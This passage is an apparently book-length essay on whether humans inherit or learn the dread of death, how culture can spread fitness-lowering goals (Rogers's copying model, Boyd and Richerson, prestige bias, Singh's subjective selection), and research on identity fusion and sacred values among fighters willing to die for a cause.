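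### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had worked through the problem with Pope, argued that a ready-made fear of death is close to impossible. He assumes that a person's concepts belong to a learned model of the world. This model is probably in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, whose fine wiring is probably random at first. The neurons that come to represent death will therefore differ from person to person, and even the region that handles language varies in position. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to lay down a circuit that fires only when a person is thinking about death. Turner infers that genes do not build such a circuit, because it would have to connect to neurons whose location is not fixed in advance.

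The senses do not pose this problem, because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places. Genes could wire those cells to a crude detector for cute faces and link the detector to a feeling of reward. A detector for a rapidly growing dark shape would work the same way. Turner also accepts that genes help to shape the whole adult brain, and so indirectly affect every concept in it. He denies only that they can attach a feeling to one particular learned concept.

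Turner considers whether genes could locate the concept of a person by its neighbours, if concepts settle in the same positions relative to one another, with edges in one place, shapes next to them and people further along. But the brain's functional areas develop very differently in people born blind. A circuit that depended on the concept being where sighted people have it would fail in them, and they would lose whatever concern for others relied on that circuit. Yet they care about other people as much as anyone does. Turner concludes that the circuit either does not exist or does not matter much.

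This example is weaker than he thinks. One critic pointed out that brains can differ in physical layout while the relations between their concepts stay the same, and that nobody knows enough about how brains store concepts to rule this out. The example also concerns the concept of a person, and the concept of death might work differently.

Turner compares genes to AI developers who want a system to value trees but cannot say before training which part of it will represent trees. He leaves three possibilities open. Genes may overcome a similar problem in a way that developers could copy, they may overcome it in a way that developers could not copy, or they may have no direct access to most of the concepts that matter to people. Turner favours the last. He first put the chance that genes had some elaborate workaround at less than 4%, raised it to about 8% after a conversation with a colleague,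 and then cut it to 3% after reading about an old dispute over why chicks peck. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking innate, but other researchers traced it to movements that the chick makes inside the egg.

The most direct objection is that genes could specify a concept by examples, without specifying where it is stored in the brain. Death follows grave illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. A brain could attach fear to whichever of its concepts best fits this description. The fit need not be exact, so it would not matter that some people believe in ghosts. Pope replied that ideas of death vary too much for this, and that children often have to learn from adults that death is bad and is not just a long sleep. If the aversion were built in, he would expect children to show it as soon as they had the concept. Slaughter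 and Griffiths's result fits his expectation better than the objector's. Turner added that illness, sleep and helplessness are themselves learned concepts, so the same problem of locating them would arise.

Pope thinks people can dread death without having inherited a specific fear of it. He would hate to have his arm turn into a balloon animal, though he has no genes specifically for that aversion. He can work out what it would be like and see that it is bad by the standards he already has. In his view, people can likewise see that death would end nearly everything they want.

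### Other accounts of where the dread comes from

Turner and Pope drew on Steven Byrnes's picture of the brain. Byrnes agrees that people are probably not born with a fear of death as such, but he gives genes a larger role than Turner's emphasis might suggest, because he thinks they specify an intricate system of rewards. He roughly guesses that describing this system would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Somebody who likes chocolate, a certain river and a certain neighbour does not have a gene for each. Genes affect his taste and sense of beauty, but he has to come across the river, and a first kiss on its bank might make him like it more. The rewards also change with age, for example at puberty. Byrnes allows that people might inherit a disposition to fear death in particular, but he thinks it would have to work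 through learning.

Cannell thinks that children learn about death from other people and are immediately terrified of it. He thinks this is because people's most basic motive is to keep the power to act, which serves almost any aim they might have, and death ends that power. Many things could kill young children before they understand the danger, so he expects them to have simple inborn detectors for loud noises, fast movement and cliffs, which protect them and guide what they learn. Similarly, a newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing nearby. This is nearly always its mother, and the chick soon learns to recognise her, but in the wrong surroundings it can attach itself to a person or a glider.

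Turner answers that the chick responds to something it can see, so imprinting does not show that genes can find an abstract idea. Cannell's mechanism seems better suited to the idea of a mother than to the idea of death, because a child meets her mother every day while the inborn detector is active but never experiences being dead. Cannell's other claim, that the dread follows from understanding what death takes away, does not depend on the mechanism, but it leaves unexplained why the children who understood death best were the least afraid.

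Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objects that Turner looks for the connection in the wrong place. Long before animals had a cortex, they had genetically built systems that regulated hunger, injury and mating. When the cortex evolved, it learned to predict the signals these systems sent about the state of the body. When a person sees a lion, the cortex recognises it, the body releases stress chemicals, and the person feels the bodily change as fear. Kulveit suggests that anyone can test this by imagining a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon. On his account, genes do not have to locate the concept of a lion, because the brain links the concept to the bodily alarm as it learns what precedes the alarm.

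The carbon dioxide experiments fit this well, since they produced terror through the body in people who lacked a structure that others had thought essential to it. But Turner asked how anyone knows that the same process lets genes influence how people react to abstract ideas, and the experiments don't settle that. People can learn to fear a lion after surviving harm from something similar, but nobody can learn to fear death from having died. The idea of death would have to become frightening through its connection with illness, injury, grief or other people's fear.

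Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejects the argument entirely. He argues that selection keeps whatever variants work, and that genes build hearts and spines without first locating anything in an adult body. In his view, scientists' inability to imagine how genes would produce a fear of death is not evidence that genes don't produce one. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that watch for predators behind them, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads. Miller regards such features as a fear of death built into the body, and sees no reason to think humans did not evolve such a fear too.

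Much of this disagreement is about words. Miller told Cannell that he meant the systems in brain and body that help animals avoid dying, not a conscious understanding of death. Cannell replied that he had been talking about the conscious understanding. Turner agreed that evolution has made people afraid in situations where they are likely to die. But Miller and Turner still disagree about what selection can adjust. Miller thinks that development hardly limits selection, while Turner thinks that selection can change people's sensitivity to pain or to cliffs much more readily than their attitude to an idea.

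### What twins can settle

Miller's other evidence came from studies of twins. He cited a 2015 analysis that pooled results on 17,804 traits from more than 14 million pairs of twins and put their average heritability at 49%. Growing up in the same family typically made almost no difference. That average covers traits ranging from metabolism to social values, but Miller reported that political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable too. Another analysis, of 134 studies, put the heritability of the main dimensions of personality at about 40%. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller took this rise as evidence against Turner and Pope, because he read them as saying that genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and that everything else comes from experience.

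Pope replied that his rough guess for the heritability of values had been about 50%. He and Turner were asking how genes come to influence values, and twin studies do not address that. Byrnes showed how a value could be heritable even though no gene specifies it. Suppose Alice's inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, comes across the ideas and adopts them. An identical twin raised elsewhere would probably do the same in time. Researchers would find that the attitude was heritable and became more so with age, even though both women had learned it from other people.

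Miller also cited brain scans, which show genetic influence throughout the cortex, not just in the older structures beneath it. Byrnes answered that this is compatible with learning, because genes could determine which regions connect to which while the details inside each region are learned.

None of these figures measures the fear of death, and one that did would not settle much. An inborn dread could have a heritability near zero, like any drive that everyone shares. An entirely learned dread might still be heritable, because anxious people would learn it more strongly. Another participant in the debate suggested more informative evidence, a genetic variant that changed how people thought about one abstract matter and had no other visible effect. Such a variant would show that genes have some fine control over ideas. For death, it would have to change how people felt about ceasing to exist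 without changing their reactions to pain, heights and suffocation. Miller's evidence includes no such variant. Until someone finds one, people probably inherit those reactions and a strong tendency to acquire the dread, but learn the idea of ceasing to exist.

### How far a culture could change it

If genes attached fear to the idea of death itself, cultural teaching could give people reasons to bear the fear but could do little to remove it, just as a doctor can do little to argue a patient out of pain.

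Pope's account gives culture far more influence. On this view, people dread death for what it would take from them, so the dread should change with what they care about. A woman whose main concern is her children's future should mind dying less once they are provided for. On Cannell's account, the fear is harder to change, because everyone who dies loses the power to act, whatever they wanted to do with it. Culture could still reduce the fear by persuading people that they will be able to act after death. Many religions teach something like this, and children learn it. Older children are more likely than younger ones to combine a belief in an afterlife with a correct biological understanding of death, particularly if their parents are religious. It is unclear whether they believe in the afterlife firmly enough to be less afraid.

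On Byrnes's view, a culture could link certain deaths to things that people already find rewarding, such as admiration. This would use existing drives rather than override them, and because people differ in what they find rewarding, the same teaching would move some of them and not others. If Kulveit is right, argument may achieve little as long as imagining death still makes the heart race, and an army would do better to rely on drill than on sermons. Miller proposes many separate systems that each respond to their own cues, few of which are present in a recruiting office. A young man's calm when he enlists would therefore be a poor guide to how he will act under shellfire.

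None of these accounts implies that culture can easily switch off the reaction to the shells. People who say they are not afraid to die are therefore poor evidence that culture can override the fear. They may have changed only their idea of death, or they may hold beliefs that control the fear, as terror management theory proposes. People who die for a cause when they can see the danger are a better test.

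## How culture can spread goals that lower fitness

A soldier who learned his devotion from other people may die for it before he has children. It seems odd that natural selection left people able to learn such devotion, because those who picked up fatal ideas from others should have left fewer descendants than those who ignored them. Over many generations, people should have become less willing to learn from each other, or better at choosing what to learn.

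*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) sets out what anthropologists call the argument from natural origins. The argument is that if the behaviour people learn from each other tended to lower fitness, selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture. Behaviour should therefore tend to raise fitness, whether or not people learned it. Anyone who accepts this can predict what people do by asking what would most raise their fitness, and can ignore how ideas spread.

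The human brain's energy use makes the argument stronger. In Walker's interview *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, Richerson, an anthropologist who helped found the study of cultural evolution, remarks that brains use too much energy for evolution to keep them unless they are useful. The human brain takes about 16% of the energy a person uses at rest, compared with perhaps 3 to 5% in other mammals. If people need such a brain to learn from each other, that learning must have raised fitness enough to make up for the energy the brain uses.

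Opponents of this reasoning often held that biology limits culture so weakly that genetic evolution can explain almost nothing about why people behave differently. Rogers thought neither side could defend its starting assumption as a general truth, and he used an imaginary species to show why.

### A species that copies

Rogers's animals, which he calls snerdwumps, live in an environment that is always in one of two states, and each state suits one of two behaviours. The right behaviour adds *b* to an animal's fitness and the wrong one subtracts *b*, so an animal that guessed would gain nothing on average.

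Some snerdwumps investigate the environment for themselves. They always identify its state correctly, but the effort and danger use up a share *c* of the benefit *b*, which leaves them with *b*(1 − *c*). Rats learn this way when they try new foods, and some eat poison. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, and copying uses up a share *s* of whatever they gain. In each generation there is a chance *u* that something disturbs the environment, after which either state is equally likely.

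Suppose that *c* is 0.9, *s* is 0 and *u* is 0.8. An investigator gains 0.1*b*. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they might copy has investigated, so their information is only one generation old. There is a 0.2 probability that no disturbance has happened since and the information is still good. After a disturbance, it is no better than a guess. Copiers therefore gain 0.2*b* on average, twice as much as investigators, so they have more young and copying spreads.

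As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If every animal copied, none would be checking the environment, and their behaviour would eventually be no better than guesswork. Selection stops favouring copying when copiers gain no more than investigators, which with these numbers happens when about 56% of the animals copy. Average fitness is then the same as it was before any of them copied, even though selection has spread copying, a simple kind of culture, through more than half the species.

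Rogers next asks how closely the animals' behaviour matches what would maximise their fitness. He measures this by the correlation *r* between behaviour and environment, which is 1 if every animal always does the right thing and 0 if they might as well guess. Once copying has stopped spreading,

*r* = (1 − *c*) / ((1 − *u*)(1 − *s*)).

The numerator is the share of the benefit that an investigator keeps, and the denominator is the average share that a copier gets from information one generation old. The match is therefore worst when the copier's share is much larger than the investigator's. If the investigator's share is larger, copying never spreads, all the animals investigate, and *r* is 1.

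With the numbers above, *r* is 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in behaviour that a theory ignoring culture would explain, which here is 25%. If *u* is 0.1, *r* is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 0.11, and the same theory would explain about 1% of the variation.

Behaviour fits the environment less well when the environment is calmer. Copiers do the right thing 55% of the time in both cases, because at that rate their average gain falls to the investigators' 0.1*b*. When *u* is 0.8, 44% of the animals still investigate and are always right, so the species as a whole does the right thing 75% of the time. When *u* is 0.1, fresh information is so reliable that copying spreads to almost 99% of the animals, and the species as a whole does the right thing only about 56% of the time.

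The result reverses if investigating uses up only 0.3 of the benefit, copying uses up none and *u* is 0.2. Then *r* is 0.875, and a theory that ignored culture would explain about 77% of the variation. Rogers expects human activities to differ in the same way. The game available to the Aché of Paraguay may change so quickly that tradition is a poor guide to what is worth hunting, and a simple evolutionary model did predict which animals and plants they would take. Hunting techniques are hard to work out alone and stay useful for a long time, so he expects such models to explain them badly.

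Rogers concludes that both extreme positions are wrong as general claims. Selection always has some influence on the snerdwumps, since *r* is never zero, but that influence can be very slight. If either position is right about humans, it must be because of something peculiar to human culture.

The model leaves out several abilities that could make culture more useful. Snerdwumps copy at random, without favouring the fittest animals or the most useful behaviour. They never improve what they copy, and they don't consider the quality of the available information when deciding whether to investigate. Human culture has plainly been useful, since it let people settle the Arctic. Rogers also assumes that a behaviour works equally well however many animals adopt it, which is seldom true of social life. His model is therefore good evidence against a claim about what must happen, but a poor guide to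 how often people learn things that harm them. Even in the model, copiers do no worse than investigators on average, so it does not explain why a whole population might adopt a goal that leaves it with fewer children than it would have had without culture.

### Why a good learner also learns harmful things

Richerson and his colleague Robert Boyd start from the fact that people, unlike the snerdwumps, improve what they copy. Over many generations, small improvements add up to things that nobody could have invented alone. Boyd and Richerson's *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* gives the example of the kayak, which Arctic hunters made from driftwood, bone, skin and sinew. Some kayaks weighed less than 15 kg, yet they were safe in rough, freezing seas, and a hunter could sustain speeds of up to 7 knots. Readers left on an Arctic beach with the right materials would almost certainly fail to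 make one, even though they know roughly what a kayak looks like. The hunters could do it because people had been passing on the skill for at least 80 generations.

Boyd and Richerson imagine moving a troop of baboons from the wetlands of the Okavango Delta to the Namibian desert. They expect the troop would soon behave much like the local baboons, because most of what a baboon needs to know is in its genes. For the same reason, baboons cannot learn to live on the tundra. People live in so many places, and their surroundings change so quickly, that they could not have evolved special knowledge of kayaks, reed rafts, blowguns or snow houses. They evolved a general ability to learn from others instead.

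A general ability makes more mistakes than a specialised one. Boyd and Richerson compare it with the dislike of bitter tastes, which protects people from many poisons. But some poisons aren't bitter, and some bitter foods, such as acorns, are edible after leaching or cooking. A tongue that could identify every chemical would do better, but it would take far too many resources to grow.

A young hunter learning to build a kayak can change one or two things about the frame and see how the boat handles, but he can't run enough trials to be sure that the change made the difference. If he demanded proof of every detail, he would never finish a boat, so he does better to take most of what his elders do on trust. He is then likely to trust them about witchcraft, what the spirits want and whom to marry, which are even harder to test.

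People acquire harmful beliefs the same way they acquire useful ones, by copying others. According to Boyd and Richerson, selection can make people somewhat more discriminating about what they copy, but it cannot stop them from acquiring harmful beliefs without also stopping them from learning useful things, such as how to build a kayak. As long as what people copy benefits them on average, selection will keep favouring those who copy.

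This answers the argument from natural origins more directly than Rogers's model does, because it allows the capacity for culture to raise fitness overall even though many things people learn lower it. We can't tell from it how much harm to expect. Learners can presumably reject some bad ideas easily, such as a kayak design that drowns its owners within a week. It is much harder to see how a way of life affects the number of descendants people leave, because the effect takes decades to appear and the number depends on many other things. If Boyd and Richerson are right, people should be especially bad at rejecting goals that lower their fitness slowly and painlessly.

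### How a goal spreads while its holders have fewer children

Prestige bias is the tendency to copy admired or successful people, even in matters unrelated to their success. It helps people choose what to copy when they can't tell good ideas from bad. For example, a boy may know who the best hunter in camp is but not whether the man's success comes from his arrows, his patience or his diet. If the boy copies all of it, he gets the useful part. This can benefit him on average, even though he also copies the hunter's superstitions.

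Prestige bias can spread a goal that lowers fitness if the people whom others admire tend to have few children. *Maladaptive ideas* (Collins, 2012) quotes Boyd and Richerson's explanation of how this might happen now. Educated professionals have high status, so others are likely to imitate them. Beliefs that help someone become a professional can therefore spread even if they limit how many children that person has, and a childless professional can still influence students and employees. Collins would put it a little differently, since being a professional does not in itself prevent anyone from having children. He contrasts Boyd and Richerson's explanation with that of economists, who usually treat family size as a rational choice between having more children and spending more on each.

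The village from the first section, where half the families aim for two children and half for four, shows how strong the influence would have to be. When all children copied their own parents, the share with the two-child ideal fell from half to a third in one generation. Suppose instead that half the children copy a schoolteacher, and that 80% of teachers favour two children because their long training leaves little time for more. A third of the children who copy their parents then adopt the two-child ideal, as do four-fifths of those who copy a teacher, which makes 57% of all children. The share rises to 60% in the next generation and settles at about 63%, even though couples with the four-child ideal still have twice as many children. If fewer than about 36% of children copied teachers, the two-child ideal would become less common from the first generation.

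The example assumes that most teachers always favour small families. If people could teach and also raise four children, the link between prestige and small families would weaken, and so would the small-family ideal. A goal can also fail because too few outsiders adopt it. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, could last only by attracting converts, and Boyd and Richerson cite them as a sect that failed to do so.

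It is uncertain whether prestige has this much influence in real life. Richerson and Boyd (2005) admit in *Not By Genes Alone* that they have no idea how many kinds of prestige-based imitation there are, and that researchers scarcely know how strong the forces of cultural evolution are in actual cases. They mostly chose examples in which one force seemed to dominate. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age' Book Club* objects that prestige works "only sometimes" and that people's specific assumptions about one another matter more. For instance, a student may copy a professor's way of arguing without wanting to live as she does.

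### Culture that circumstances evoke

Tooby and Cosmides suspected that social scientists attribute too much of culture to copying. They asked readers to imagine jukeboxes that all have the same large stock of records and the same program for picking one according to local conditions. Every jukebox in Brazil would play one tune and every jukebox in England another, though none had copied its neighbours. Many differences between human groups might arise in the same way, because people with the same evolved minds respond alike to the same surroundings. They called this evoked culture.

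In *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, Nettle and Heintz give the example of a community that runs short of food. Its members might all become more frugal and lose their taste for showy waste without anyone setting an example. A wish for small families could likewise appear in thousands of households at once, without the village schoolteachers spreading it, if those households all faced the same change in wages and child survival.

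Evolved minds may also supply much of the content of what people learn from each other. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer worked among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon, who believe in malevolent ghosts that can pass through solid objects. Fang children have to hear about ghosts, but no one needs to tell them that a ghost can see or that it wants things, because children assume this of any being with a mind. Laws show a similar pattern. Nettle and Heintz report two studies in which Western volunteers read lists of offences from unfamiliar legal codes, including codes from ancient Sumer and premodern China, and predicted which offences carried the heavier punishments much better than chance.

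Nettle and Heintz point out that the jukebox was a deliberate exaggeration and that Tooby and Cosmides also accepted that ideas pass from person to person. Both sides agree that social learning depends on evolved abilities, as Nettle had argued in *Beyond nature versus culture*, so they disagree about how much these abilities restrict what other people can teach.

### The leash and the wary listener

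The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that genes hold culture on a leash. In Walker's interview, Richerson credits Wilson with observing that culture selects for genes that steer culture towards higher fitness. If a fatal belief keeps spreading, people who are naturally slow to accept it will leave more descendants, and over many generations the population should become harder to convince. This can happen even if nobody notices that the belief is harmful.

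Rogers's *r* is one measure of the length of such a leash. The leash is short when *r* is near 1 and long when *r* is 0.11, but it never disappears. Nettle and Heintz think that its length varies from one part of culture to another and that researchers have to determine it case by case.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is a leading defender of the view that people are hard to convince. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would take advantage of them, and they would be better off not listening. People still talk to each other, so they have presumably evolved ways of deciding what to trust. They ask whether a claim is plausible, whether the speaker knows the subject and whether he might have a reason to mislead them. Psychologists call this epistemic vigilance.

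This is a serious objection to Boyd and Richerson because it means that learners can do more than trust their elders or run their own experiments. If a recruiter urges a young man to die for his country, the young man can consider what the recruiter stands to gain and whether the recruiter has ever been in danger, and he can ask his uncle's opinion. The two accounts also make different predictions. If people mostly copy those with prestige, a false idea should spread easily once a prestigious person holds it, but if they are vigilant, it should fail unless its content is compelling or believing it is convenient.

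The exception for convenient ideas matters a great deal for goals. A young woman who hears that a life without children can be good may find the idea plausible, trust the speaker and see that it suits her other plans. She can be vigilant and still not notice that the idea will lower her fitness, because she is not trying to protect her fitness. Vigilance would lead people to reject goals that conflict with everything they want, but it protects them much less against goals that serve one evolved motive, such as the desire for status, at the expense of reproduction.

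### Culture as a tool for old motives

Male bowerbirds build elaborate structures to attract females, and those that live near people decorate them with plastic chips, coins and rifle shells, which they did not evolve to use. *The Gene's-Eye View of Culture* (Baumard, André and colleagues, 2023) argues that selection gave the birds the goal of attracting females and the flexibility to pursue it with whatever they could find. Apes that sleep on shredded newspaper are similarly using a new material to satisfy an inherited desire for a comfortable nest.

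Baumard and colleagues think that cosmetics, religious rituals and political constitutions are human versions of the bowerbird's decorated bower. In pursuit of status, mates, allies and other things that mattered to fitness, people invent them, adjust them and eventually abandon them for something that seems to work better. If so, evolutionary theory doesn't need an extra force that acts on ideas as though they were genes. Boyer takes a similar position in *Ecology and the production of cultural materials* (2025). He finds it ambiguous to say that people "inherit" culture and would rather ask what motivates them to produce it. His examples include violence between groups and mystical explanations of misfortune.

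Singh (2025), in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, applies the idea to traditions found almost everywhere, such as shamanism, hero stories, dance songs and systems of justice. People across societies want to heal the sick, explain misfortune, calm babies and get others to cooperate. They keep whatever seems to help, so they arrive at similar traditions independently. Singh predicts that people without any culture, placed in an empty country, would eventually develop most of these traditions.

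In Singh's account, a tradition has to seem useful to the people who keep it, but it need not be useful. A healing ceremony, for example, can survive for centuries without curing anyone. Similarly, a goal can serve an old motive well and still reduce the number of a person's descendants. A woman might satisfy her desire for respect in a modern way, by working for twenty years to become a judge, and have no children as a result. Her case is consistent with Singh's theory and with the view of Nettle and Heintz, who say that today's low birth rates clearly do not maximise fitness.

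The two camps agree that learned goals can lower fitness but disagree about why these goals motivate people. Singh argues, as do Baumard and colleagues, that a learned goal gets its power from the older motive it serves. Boyd and Richerson's account allows that people may adopt a goal just because others hold it, but it does not show that such a goal could override an active drive without help from an older motive.

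Several replies to Singh published in July 2026 criticised him on this point. *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems* argues that people learn goals as well as methods from each other, and that these goals build up over time in ways that a fixed hierarchy of evolved motives cannot explain. Other commentators add that social norms affect which goals people keep and which they suppress. Nobody could want to be a concert pianist before there were pianos, concerts and people who cared about them. Singh can answer that the pianist still has a very old desire for admiration. But if she goes on practising for hours after she has given up performing, he has to find another motive that the practice serves.

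The same difficulty arises with rules. Nettle and Heintz cite experiments from 2025 in which people obeyed arbitrary rules at a cost to themselves, simply because someone told them these were the rules. They obeyed more readily when they thought others expected it. Nettle and Heintz explain this obedience by an evolved motive, although it looks like a learned goal that motivates people in its own right. In their account, people choose whom to cooperate with, and someone who behaves as others expect is an easier partner, so selection favoured people who felt uncomfortable about breaking even a pointless rule. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it could account for obedience to almost any rule.

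### What would separate the two camps

In Walker's interview, Boyd describes an experiment by the cognitive scientist Bill Thompson in which people had to find a good sorting method. About 10% or fewer found the best method on their own. Others could then copy it, but about half of those who tried got it wrong. When people could see how much each person had earned, they focused on the highest earners, and the best method spread to everyone despite the errors. Without that information, the method stayed about as rare as if everyone had worked alone.

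These people looked for evidence that a method worked rather than copying blindly, as Singh would expect. The result also fits Boyd and Richerson's claim that copying the successful can spread good ideas. But the experimenter showed them the relevant measure of success, and nobody does that for fitness. A more informative experiment would have someone the others admired for an unrelated reason use a visibly worse method. If many still copied that person, prestige would be influencing their choices even when it didn't help them find what works.

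Migration offers a way to test, outside the laboratory, whether circumstances evoke people's goals or people learn them from others. Suppose people from two countries settle in the same town and face the same wages, prices and dangers. If circumstances evoke their goals, the two groups should soon want much the same things. If they learn their goals from others, the difference between the groups should last as long as they keep learning from different people, and it should shrink fastest among those who mix most. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two groups face the same conditions.

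The camps also differ about the past. Many evolutionary psychologists explain behaviour that lowers fitness as a mismatch with modern surroundings. Boyd and Richerson's trade-off, however, should operate wherever people depend on skills they cannot check for themselves, which includes every society of foragers. Mismatch could not be the whole explanation if learned goals that leave people with fewer descendants were common among foragers living much as their ancestors did, but the trade-off would explain little that mismatch does not if such goals appeared only in rich modern countries.

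None of these observations would prove that a learned goal can override a drive, since people may pursue a goal they learned from others because it serves an older motive. To prove it, researchers would need to see what happens when the goal stops serving that motive. Singh expects people to give up a tradition when they find something that seems to serve the same purpose better. If the soldier is devoted because he wants honour, he should accept a safe posting that brings him just as much honour, provided nobody would think less of him for taking it. If he stayed at his post anyway, Singh would have to find another motive, most likely the soldier's attachment to the men beside him.

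## Dying for a cause

In *Altruism in Suicide Terror Organizations*, Qirko (2009) quotes the psychologist Clark McCauley, who concluded from research on American troops that most men in combat fight less for a cause or a country than for their friends. If this explains every death for a cause, armies and movements succeed by drawing on an evolved motive, loyalty to friends, and the learned goal has little force of its own.

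The possible explanations make different predictions. If dying for a cause draws on attachment to kin, volunteers should die for comrades who have become like family, and feel love for them or grief at losing them. If it draws on the desire for status, volunteers should want an audience and dread shame more than death. If a learned goal can override the drive to live, some people should die for strangers or for an idea even when nobody will admire them and their families beg them not to. They should also want to live, because otherwise there is no drive to override. A conscript who charges because an officer will shoot him if he doesn't is not an example of override either, because he is still acting out of fear of death.

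### Fighters and their battalions

In 2011 the Oxford anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse went to Misrata, Libya, where thousands of civilians had taken up arms against Muammar Gaddafi. A rebel leader told him that the rebels had simply called their friends and asked whether they wanted to die. Whitehouse and his student Brian McQuinn surveyed 179 surviving members of four battalions. *What Motivates Extreme Self-Sacrifice?*, in Pacific Standard, gives Whitehouse's account of the results. About half of the men had fought on the front line, and the rest had done support work, such as driving or repairing ambulances.

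The survey measured identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group that the psychologist William Swann and his colleagues had identified a few years earlier. In the usual test, people look at a row of pictures in which a small circle stands for themselves and a large one for the group. The most strongly fused pick the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one. At least 96% of the Libyans chose the highest levels of fusion for their families, their own battalions and the other battalions. Fewer than 1% were fused with people who supported the revolution but had not joined a battalion.

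Whitehouse then asked the men which single group they were most fused with. Nearly half of the frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of the men in support roles. He thinks the frontline fighters grew closer because they went through worse things together.

The survey is valuable because these men had risked their lives, but it took place afterward, so it cannot show that fusion made them volunteer. Men who already cared most about their battalions may have gone to the front, and the survey left out those who died. The men in support roles were also strongly fused with their battalions, so fusion alone does not explain who fought at the front. More than half of the frontline fighters still put their families first.

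Whitehouse (2018), in *Dying for the group*, builds a general theory on this and other research. He argues that fusion motivates extreme self-sacrifice, and that fusion comes either from intense shared experiences, such as painful rituals and combat, or from a belief in shared biology. It would have helped bands of ancient foragers stand together when each man was tempted to run. Armies, cults and terrorist cells later exploited it, and religions and nations extended it to millions of people who never meet.

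Selection could have favoured such a tendency if it depended on who else was there. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* presents a mathematical model in which costly help for a group can evolve if individuals give it only to those who have shared past experiences with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raiders attack ten men. Each man has a 5% chance of dying if all ten stand and a 20% chance if all ten run. But a man who runs while the other nine stand has only a 2% chance of dying, so everyone is tempted to run. A willingness to stand can still spread if the men who have it mostly fight beside one another, which can happen if they remember who went through the last ordeal with them and stand only with those men.

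The men in this example survive 95% of the time. A disposition that increased fitness at those odds might still motivate a soldier who knows he will die, but selection would have favoured it for its effects in less dangerous fights.

Fusion researchers mostly describe something that looks like the recruitment of evolved drives. *Fusing concept to theory* reports that identical twins tend to be more fused with each other than fraternal twins are, and more willing to die for each other. People fused with a group also tend to talk about its members as brothers, according to *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists*. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* suggests that fusion blurs the difference between helping the group and helping oneself. If so, a soldier may feel an attack on his unit as an attack on himself, and his urge to protect himself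 may serve the group.

The more recent *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* defines fusion broadly enough that people can fuse with a value or an abstraction, such as freedom or democracy. People are not related to these ideas and have not suffered alongside them. Either attachment to kin can extend to ideas, in which case it is hard to say what it could not extend to, or some ideas motivate people without it.

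### What people say and what they do

Most studies of fusion measure what people say they would do. Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2010) asked Spaniards whether they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save five other Spaniards. About three-quarters of the strongly fused participants said they would, compared with about a quarter of the rest. Participants risked nothing by saying yes, and those who felt strongly about their group may have said it partly to express that feeling.

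The same caution applies to an experiment by Swann and colleagues that *Fusing concept to theory* describes. They led people to think about biological traits they shared with their group, which made the group seem more like family and made people say they were more willing to fight or die for it. Because the researchers changed people's sense of kinship, this is better evidence about causes than a survey, but the effect was still on what people said they would do. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others’ political struggles* lists the outcomes that fusion studies have used, and joining a revolutionary battalion is one of the few in which anyone faced danger.

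Scott Atran, an anthropologist who has interviewed militants in several countries, puts more weight on their beliefs. He and his colleagues study "sacred values", which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. Berns and Atran (2012), in *The biology of cultural conflict*, describe an experiment that tested such values with real money. Volunteers in a brain scanner considered statements that most people would find repugnant, such as that they were willing to kill an innocent person. They could later earn money by signing the statements. Signing committed them to nothing, so it could compromise only their integrity.

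The researchers found that sacred values activated brain regions associated with judging right and wrong, and that this activity was stronger in people who were more active in organised groups. The regions that calculate costs and benefits were not more active, although they should have been if people treated sacred values as very large benefits. Statements that contradicted a person's sacred values also activated the amygdala, which is consistent with alarm or anger.

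This suggests that people can follow a rule without first working out what they would gain from it, but it doesn't show why they follow it. Someone might refuse to sign because the statement is wrong, because signing would be shameful, or because the thought of signing makes him feel sick. Turning down some money is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up one's life.

For a 2017 study, *The devoted actor's will to fight and the spiritual dimension of human conflict*, Gómez, Atran and colleagues interviewed frontline fighters against Islamic State in Iraq and ran follow-up online experiments in Spain. The most committed fighters were both fused with a group and devoted to a sacred value, and were ready to forsake even their families for that value. They also thought an army's spiritual strength mattered more than its weapons. The researchers compared what the fighters said with what they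 had done, which few laboratory studies can do.

If fighters will abandon their real relatives for a value, they cannot be acting out of attachment to those relatives. They may still be acting out of attachment to comrades who hold the same value, and nearly all of them had such comrades. To separate commitment to the value from attachment to comrades, researchers would need to study fighters whose comrades had given up the cause and wanted to go home.

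Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported an armed group associated with al-Qaeda. The men rated their willingness to fight and die for various values. They gave higher ratings for sacred values, and while doing so they showed less activity in a region at the front of the brain that helps people weigh decisions. When the researchers told them that their peers were less willing to fight, many lowered their own ratings, so even men who seemed to have stopped weighing the consequences were still influenced by what others thought. As in the trolley study, the men did not have to act on their answers.

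### Real families and imitation ones

Suicide attacks are harder to explain than courage in battle, because the attacker normally expects to die. Qirko thinks an evolved tendency to exchange favours is unlikely to explain them, since a dead attacker can't receive anything in return. Mario Ferrero, an economist, suggests that organisations give recruits honour and privileges beforehand and punish them for backing out. Qirko doubts that recruits would think a few weeks of glory worth the rest of their lives.

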